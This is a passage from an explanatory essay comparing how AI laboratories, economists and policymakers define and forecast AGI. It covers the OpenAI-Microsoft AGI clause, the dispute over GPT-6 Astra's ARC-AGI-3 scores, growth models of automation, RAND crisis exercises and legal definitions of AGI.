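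OpenAI's automated researcher could arrive well before the AI Futures forecast's superhuman AI researcher, although the two sound alike and have similar dates. A system might complete large projects on its own and still do worse research than the best people in the field. Treating OpenAI's March 2028 target as support for the AI Futures forecast would therefore confuse two different thresholds.

The remaining milestones are harder to put in order because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. The competent level should come before powerful AI, since the median skilled adult is a much lower standard than a Nobel laureate. But a system could do Nobel-level work in several sciences while scoring badly on long-term memory, and so reach Amodei's milestone before Hendrycks's. A system could also automate AI research but be useless for nursing or construction, in which case it wouldn't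 meet the charter's definition if physical work counts. A forecast for the automated coder therefore gives no definite date for charter AGI, even though newspapers may describe both as forecasts of human-level AI.

### The $100 billion definition

Most of the table supports the common view that laboratories forecast when capabilities will arrive and leave the economic effects to others. The best-known exception is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI.

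The charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a financial definition. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The reported wording refers to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, not to profits that OpenAI has already earned, so the definition is a less clear counterexample than it seems. Someone would have had to estimate what a system could earn, which depends on prices, competitors and customers as well as on the system. The definition therefore measures commercial value, which can rise or fall without any change in what AI can do. A very capable model might fail the test because rivals offered something similar for less, while a popular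 product well short of human ability might pass it.

The definition was also meant to determine when one company would lose its rights to another's technology, so OpenAI's staff may not have had $100 billion in mind when they forecast AGI. It is a counterexample to the claim that laboratories always define AGI by capability, but only weak evidence about what they forecast.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition, so it is unclear whether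 the $100 billion test still applied.

The clause appears to have ended. Under terms that the two companies published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred the clause's end from the phrase about technology progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same conclusion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided better evidence in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

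### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

Brockman made that remark on 3 September 2026 at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, where he also told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, Business Standard reported. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and said that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes Brockman's reply that the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

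Others looked at the same model, Astra, and disagreed. The dispute is unusually useful for studying definitions because nobody had to predict future progress. People could still disagree about what Astra could do, but they had the same published test results.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the environments. Astra's score depended heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used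 OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With its effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, far above its best result on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% on the second harness with the previous model's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

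ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn to do anything a person can learn to do, just as efficiently. It called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which Astra did not do. Even a perfect score would not have shown that Astra met the definition, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals and so lack the complexity of the real world.

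People can also disagree about the words "system" and "efficiently" in that definition. The relevant score is 99.9% if memory management counts as part of the system, but people who want to compare models under identical conditions will cite 62.7%. In a run on the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But its full evaluations cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Astra had therefore reached human efficiency in actions, but people who measure efficiency by money or energy may reasonably deny that it learns as efficiently as a person.

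Testing Astra against the charter's definition requires different evidence. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These results show progress towards working unaided, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks, which would have been the most relevant number.

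Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten very different tasks, and AGI Society reports that the two would take success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus thought Astra managed one or two.

Under Chalmers's test, the two sides would stop using the term "AGI" and see whether they still disagreed. They might well disagree about whether Astra can do most paid work better than people, and about how well its success in closed games predicts success in messier settings. Further trials could help answer these factual questions. They would not settle whether AGI must include physical work, whether added memory counts as part of the system, or whether eight tasks out of ten are enough, because those are decisions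 about how to define the term.

It is hard to say how much of the dispute is factual, because neither Brockman nor Huang gave a usable definition of "AGI". If Brockman agreed with Marcus that Astra can do only one or two of the ten tasks, and still called it AGI, their disagreement about whether Astra is AGI would be verbal. If he thought it could do eight, they would have a factual dispute that an experiment could resolve. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

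Arguments about AGI are more productive when the term is defined, because readers can tell whether they dispute the definition or the assessment. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He asked it to produce original research on entrepreneurship. It found a good question and suitable data, but it wrote 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also designed a plausible business, though Mollick stopped before learning whether it could run one.

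Toner had recommended "superintelligence" to anyone who needed a single term, arguing that it was still far enough from existing systems to point in a clear direction. On 22 November 2026, after the news of the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived too. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. The two men can agree about both the proof and the cars, and their disagreement is largely about whether a superintelligence has to be able to drive.

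### Whether the earliest dates are for a milder AGI

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks the term "AGI" has been weakening. In January 2026, she responded in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She objected that the model could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and that it lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Ball and Cotra both used the wording of OpenAI's charter, so their dispute was at least partly about what Opus 4.5 could do. But Cotra also thought the term "practically begs to be watered down", and she tries to avoid it.

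She later extended this to forecasts, claiming that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of it. She gave no survey data, but some effect of this kind is almost unavoidable. Two people might both expect AI to do most office tasks in 2027 and to outdo top experts at everything in 2034. If one calls the 2027 system AGI and the other reserves the word for the 2034 system, they agree about the future, but only the person with the milder definition will appear in a list of people with short timelines. Lists of the earliest forecasts therefore tend to favor mild definitions, even if nobody has changed a definition to win an argument.

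Those who forecast early dates also include people who expect unusually fast progress, and some of them set very demanding thresholds. The AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI and Amodei's for Nobel-level AI are among the earliest, and neither is for a mild AGI. Cotra claims only a tendency, and her charge fits people who say that AGI already exists much better than it fits these forecasters.

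Toner's account suggests a different objection to the claim that people have watered down AGI. She thinks the term was always a "fuzzy cloud", so it had no stronger meaning to lose. The early history gives both views some support. METR's *AGI* cites a 1997 definition that is about as demanding as any in use today. It describes AI that rivals the human brain and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. But Toner notes that when the term spread in the early 2000s, it mainly served to distinguish general systems from programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. Someone who calls a broadly useful chatbot AGI may be returning to that sense rather than diluting a stricter one.

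In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the variety of AGI definitions "a symptom, not the disease". They would doubt that a stricter definition can solve the problem, because a system's properties don't determine its effects.

Cotra's proposed replacement avoids part of this difficulty by including the physical world. She forecasts a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. If companies left people to build and maintain the power stations, the milestone might remain unmet even if AI could do the work. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain quickly once it can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

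She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She also suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. If she is right, many of those who give the earliest dates for AGI expect less from the next decade than she does, even though she denies that AGI has arrived.

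## Economic milestones: what economists forecast

Economists' forecasts of AI's effects on output, productivity and employment range from a productivity gain too small for most people to notice to growth so fast that the world economy doubles in less than three years.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than AGI, since a system could transform society by speeding up science even if it lacked many human abilities.

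That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI meets it if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons drive the transition directly. AI can also qualify on ability alone, if it can do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, and can do them unaided at about the cost of hiring people.

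A system could pass this wage test before any employer had used it, and so before it had changed society. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, and relied on the detailed definition where precision mattered. Anyone who quotes this as a forecast of a new industrial revolution by 2036 may be confusing when AI becomes capable enough with when it changes the economy.

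Later attempts did not remove the ambiguity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the "4th industrial revolution" that other writers expect from AI.

Economic growth is easier to measure. An earlier forecast by Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that makes gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grow by 20–30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses almost the same threshold but requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The difference matters after a disaster. If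 output fell from 100 to 70 and then recovered to 95 in a year, it would have grown by 36%, which is explosive by Davidson's definition but not by Erdil and Besiroglu's.

To see how far apart the economic milestones are, it helps to convert growth rates into doubling times. An economy that grows at a yearly rate $g$ doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
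|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.28 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.41 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.59 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, the American economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1947. An economist who expects AI to raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% is forecasting a large change by historical standards, since the economy would double eight years sooner. But that growth would still be far from explosive. China, which Davidson cites as an example of very fast growth, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018 while catching up with richer countries.

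### What a growth forecast implies about AI

Most economists forecast a growth rate over a fixed period, as the participants in Karger's 2026 study did. Such a forecast doesn't give a date for the arrival of very capable AI. A system that first runs in the last month of a decade hardly changes that decade's average growth. A higher average doesn't identify a date either, because nine years at 2.5% followed by one at 30% average about 5% a year, the same as steady growth of 5%.

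A probability of explosive growth tells us more, but only together with a second number. Suppose that explosive growth requires a certain AI system. Then

$$P(\text{growth}) = P(\text{system}) \times P(\text{growth} \mid \text{system}),$$

where the last term is the chance of explosive growth if the system exists. Davidson gives both terms. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century above 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one third, which makes the overall chance of explosive growth more than 10%. A reader who took that 10% for his forecast of the AI system would underestimate it by a factor of three.

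Most economists publish only the number on the left, the probability of explosive growth. A 5% chance of explosive growth by 2050 could come from an economist who gives the system a 50% chance of arriving and explosive growth a 10% chance if it does. It could also come from one who gives the system a 10% chance and explosive growth a 50% chance if it arrives. The first economist may agree with the laboratories about capabilities and disagree about the economy, while the second doubts that the system will exist. From the 5% alone, we can infer only that the system's probability is at least 5%.

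Davidson considered a survey of experts on long-run growth. Every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. He thinks they probably put the chance of explosive growth well below 1%. But the survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance, and the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. An average over so many years can also hide a late acceleration, since seventy years at 2% followed by five at 30% average only 3.7%. The survey is reasonable evidence that growth experts did not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence about when they expected any particular AI system.

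### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which covers small savings in particular tasks. If a task accounts for 10% of the economy and AI makes it a fifth cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%. Acemoglu needs to know how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there:

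1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy. Economists call these tasks "exposed".
2. Automation pays for only about 23% of the exposed work, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI lowers the cost of that work by an average of a little over 14%. (This is the saving that his final result implies.)
4. Multiplying these numbers gives the gain in productivity:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.143 \approx 0.0066.$$

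The result is a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu regards even this as an upper limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports a figure of about 0.55% and Acemoglu's complaint that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is higher, between 1.1% and 1.6% over ten years according to MIT. An extra 1.5% spread over ten years would raise annual growth from 2.5% to about 2.65%. At that rate, the economy would double in 26.5 years instead of 28.

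Acemoglu has justified the second step in two ways. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 23% in his paper comes from a separate study of automation. He told an MIT interviewer in 2025 that much of the exposed work would not be profitable to automate. In a 2026 essay summarised by Inc. Russia, he instead uses the history of electricity and computers to argue that firms will automate only a quarter of the exposed work within ten years. Both arguments lead to about 5% of all work, but progress in AI would affect them differently, because cheaper and better systems would make more tasks profitable to automate without necessarily helping firms reorganise faster.

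Acemoglu's forecast and a laboratory's forecast of "AGI by 2030" diverge at the first step. His 20% covers simple office and cognitive tasks that he expects AI to be able to do by the end of the 2020s. The calculation assumes this capability and doesn't test it. If AI could instead do 60% of all work, automating all of it were profitable, and the costs of that work fell by half, the same multiplication would give a 30% gain in productivity over ten years, about 45 times Acemoglu's result. The theorem is unreliable for changes this large, but the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on what AI can do.

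The formula also omits feedback from AI speeding up research or helping to build more AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. This seems a fair criticism of the paper's scope, though Acemoglu states that his result holds only while AI works by making particular tasks cheaper or more productive. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors, share of the economy and cost savings, with its own inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, so its results also depend on an assumed level of AI ability.

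A small productivity gain calculated for AI of limited ability is therefore compatible with an early date for AGI. But Acemoglu does disagree with the laboratories about capability. In *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, a December 2024 opinion article in Mint, he took AGI to mean AI that can perform any human cognitive task and doubted the industry's timelines. He expected AI to take much longer to acquire the judgement and social skills that most jobs require. Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) quotes him as expecting no current occupation to disappear within five or ten years. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near.

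In May 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would reach human level in most professional tasks, including law and accounting, within 12 to 18 months. Later that year he published a summary of Acemoglu's essay. In the essay, Acemoglu assumes that AI will still be limited to simple office and cognitive tasks at the end of the decade, so the two men disagree about capability unless "human level" means much less than it appears to.

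Acemoglu has kept his forecast, but he has become more cautious about some of its inputs. In the 2026 essay he acknowledged that models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he saw few ready-made applications that changed how firms produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he called the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". His number refers to a share of the work people do, although the headline says 5% of *jobs* will change.

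Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Acemoglu also thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. This doesn't contradict the 5% figure, because displaced jobs and automated tasks are different measures. But it isn't obvious how automating 5% of work would displace 10% of jobs, unless many employers eliminate a whole job when AI takes over part of it.

### Why effects may come later than capabilities

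Acemoglu, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks firms must reorganise their work before AI saves them much money. This includes dividing tasks between models and people and deciding what they want from the technology. Engineers who write code with AI may spend much of the time they save fixing that code.

This reorganisation is an investment, because a firm pays staff to redesign its procedures before it produces any more. Its measured productivity may therefore fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that American data for 2025 suggested a move from this investment phase into a "harvest phase", but that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. Acemoglu, by contrast, sees no effect of AI in the productivity statistics yet.

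Even a small weakness in an AI system can remove much of its benefit. Acemoglu has dictated with speech recognition software since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version has a claimed accuracy of 99%, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter. The software would score almost perfectly on a benchmark, even though its user still has to do much of the checking.

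Bottleneck tasks can limit growth in a similar way across the whole economy. Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, and AI learns to do nine of them at almost no cost. If people move to the remaining work and nothing else runs short, they can make ten times as much. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 26% a year, a little short of explosive. After that, output can grow only as fast as people add hours to the remaining work or get better at it.

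The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors build this idea into a growth model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. In the model, growth can remain limited even when almost all tasks are automated, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Davidson accepts that this could happen, for example if people want human carers. But he thinks firms may eventually automate every essential task or reorganise their work so that they no longer need it. He also lists regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments as possible bottlenecks, and estimates that there is less than a 50% chance that any bottleneck prevents 30% growth. He says he spent very little time on this estimate.

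Electrification is the usual evidence that such delays can last for decades. Acemoglu dates the first central power stations in New York and London to 1881, and only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s, about forty years later. This fits the two to four decades it took for productivity to rise across American manufacturing. If AI spread at the same rate from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, half of firms and homes would be using it by the early 2060s.

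There are good reasons to expect software to spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to install wiring and motors, and power companies had to build a network to reach them. AI reaches most offices through computers and internet connections they already have, and a developer can improve the product for every customer at once. Acemoglu already assumes faster adoption than electricity had. In his calculation, AI takes ten years to be adopted for a quarter of the exposed work, whereas electricity took forty years to reach half of factories and homes.

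He nevertheless suspects that AI could spread more slowly than electricity because companies have so much to reorganise. Many people can use a chatbot every day without changing how their firm works, so quick access doesn't guarantee that gains will soon follow. But Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who automate whole sequences of work with AI agents and finish tasks in hours.

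The length of the delay probably also depends on the capability. A tool that helps with part of a job forces a firm to redesign the job around it, whereas a system that could fully replace a remote worker might take over the worker's account, instructions and deadlines with much less disruption. If so, we cannot add the delay observed with today's chatbots to a forecast date for AGI. Legal responsibility and customers' trust could still slow adoption of the more capable system.

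### Economists who model full automation

Some economists have modelled what would happen if AI could do nearly all human work. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed such models in 2020, and Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the results as ranging from moderately faster growth to output that approaches infinity in finite time. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence comes into wide use and by roughly 40% a year afterwards.

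These predictions depend mainly on whether investment can increase the supply of labour. Davidson argues that until about 1880, more output supported a larger population, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth accelerated. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the cycle, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. If AI systems can replace workers, a society can again turn output into labour by building more AI systems.

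Erdil and Besiroglu show that this could be enough without any further technological progress. They use a standard model of production,

$$Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3},$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is a fixed level of technology, $L$ is the number of workers and $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines. If both $L$ and $K$ double, output doubles. At present, investment can add machines but not workers, so each further machine adds less output than the one before. Once AI systems count as workers, investment can increase both. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

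$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7},$$

where $c$ is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job and $s$ is the share of output that society invests.

If society invests a fifth of its output, growth can be explosive only if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost from the price of computer chips and the computation a human brain performs, assuming software as efficient as the brain. They also get about $15,000, so their example only just reaches explosive growth. If society invested 15% of output, the limit would fall to about $10,000 and growth would stay below 30%. Their estimate holds the price of chips constant, but cheaper chips would make explosive growth easier to reach.

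When research also improves technology, the economy can accelerate even if extra capital brings diminishing returns. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, AI has replaced workers and a 1% increase in capital raises output by $\beta$%. Growth accelerates if $\beta$ plus a measure of the returns to research exceeds one. Published estimates put that measure at about 0.32 for the American economy, so $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.68. These estimates already reflect that new ideas are becoming harder to find.

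Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, while Davidson says only that the chance is more than 10%. Their definitions of explosive growth differ only in unusual cases, so they can't explain much of any gap between the estimates. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* calls Davidson's claim that growth could reach 30% a "startling prediction", but without an AI advance that could produce such growth, Davidson was most inclined to expect growth to slow.

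Few of these models give a date. The one that comes closest is by David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, and is fitted to the history of world output. Its median for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. It does not forecast AI separately. Davidson does not trust the model by default, because it assumes that higher output still leads to a larger population. In 2021, he also saw the lack of any sign of acceleration in economic data as a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next couple of decades.

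To estimate when the AI itself would arrive, Davidson cited other kinds of forecast, including a survey of AI practitioners, Cotra's estimate of about a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2080, and his own estimate of about 15% by the same year, based on historical comparisons. When economists combine a growth model with forecasts like these, the model determines the size of the effect, but the date still comes mostly from people who forecast capabilities.

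## Strategic milestones: what policymakers prepare for

Policymakers tend to care more about when AI will force a government to act than about when it will match people at most tasks. An AI capability is strategically significant if it changes the balance of power between states or creates a danger that a government must address. A system that could track every submarine at sea would qualify even if it could do nothing else, because nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to deter an attack. A system as capable as an average office worker might not qualify at first if every major power acquired it in the same month.

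At an event on AGI and global risk, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants argued that definitions based on benchmarks are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to look for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or shape military outcomes.

Strategic significance is a much lower bar than decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on every rival. An article in Lawfare discusses the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that confers such an advantage simply by existing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that this kind of expectation is itself dangerous because it could drive states into an all-out race. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter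 conflict.

Any capability that brings decisive advantage is also strategically significant, so a consistent forecaster can't give decisive advantage an earlier median date than the first strategically significant capability. But a country could gain a useful advantage in codebreaking without ever coming close to dominating its rivals, so a forecast of the first strategically significant capability doesn't give a date for decisive advantage.

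### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has studied how people might respond to such events by simulating crises. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants discuss the crisis and recommend a course of action to the president. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours, which works out to roughly 13 people per session.

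Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It has two turns:

1. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company asks the US government for direct support, after crossing a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

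The participants had to judge whether to believe the Chinese schedule and the American claim. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

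Participants' recommendations also depended on what they feared most. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who put more weight on AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

Definitions probably explain less of this than they seem to. Someone who defines AGI as a technology that gives its first owner a lasting lead has built a forecast of its effects into the definition. The participants could drop the word "AGI" and ask how long China would stay ahead if it crossed the company's threshold first. If one answered two months and another ten years, they would have a factual dispute about the same system. RAND's players also brought their own definitions, so the exercises can't show what the same people would have recommended under different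 ones.

Participants who agreed completely about the facts might still have given different advice. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. A participant who wants an understanding with China may expect AGI in the same year as one who wants to race.

The first turn of Two Moonshots also exposes a gap in the idea of a strategic milestone, because the crisis begins with a report about what China *intends* to build, before anyone has built anything new. Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), asks whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If a belief that AGI is near can upset relations between states, governments may have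 to act years before AGI exists, or even if it never does.

### A narrow capability that mattered first

Other RAND scenarios do not require general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic. A model that could design the virus might be useless for most office work.

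OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how dangerous its models are. Under the 2025 version, a model counted as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, while people were still arguing about whether it was AGI.

By then the US government had already responded to earlier models with Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences when models such as Anthropic's Mythos were revealing alarming vulnerabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave officials 30 days to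 prioritise the cybersecurity of national security and military systems.

The order also encourages but does not require developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

If strategic significance means a danger that a government must act on, AI had probably reached it in cybersecurity by June, three months before OpenAI rated Astra. Astra may then have made the danger worse. A forecaster who predicted "a strategically important AI by 2026" has a good case for being right, whereas the verdict on a forecast of "AGI by 2026" still depends on how AGI is defined.

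It is much less clear that AI has changed the balance between states. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner, who can then repair it. Who gains depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders can fix what it finds, and a rating of the model's abilities measures neither. Thirty days of early access helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws in that time. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on whether a new capability meaningfully changes the existing risk, including the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

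The June order isn't conclusive evidence of danger either, because governments sometimes overreact to a threat or ignore one for years. The date of an executive order therefore partly reflects politics, which makes strategic significance harder to forecast than a test score. Two people who agree about what Mythos and Astra can do might still disagree about whether a government must act.

Sarma and colleagues suggest more observable triggers for governments to reassess their plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are capability milestones much like those the laboratories forecast. Policy analysts who try to specify what they are watching for therefore name capabilities too, which contradicts the common claim that laboratories forecast when capabilities will arrive while policymakers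 watch for strategic effects.

### Definitions in laws and diplomacy

In July 2025, US Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that would have created an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" could move the date when AGI counts as having arrived years earlier, since it might cover a system that falls short of people but could match them after more development.

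The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created a similar committee without that definition. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. The omission may matter little in practice, because the committee has to study and plan for any AI more advanced than existing systems, whether or not it counts as AGI. A definition would matter more if the arrival of AGI triggered a legal duty, as it once did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

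Section 1535 calls for forecasts "across multiple time horizons" but gives no year for AGI. Its dates are administrative, and none is a forecast by Congress of when AGI will arrive. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of 2027.

Other laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses $10^{26}$. Regulators can check this number before anyone has tested the model, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. If a better training method halves the computation a model needs from $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a developer can build an equally capable model and stay below the European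 threshold.

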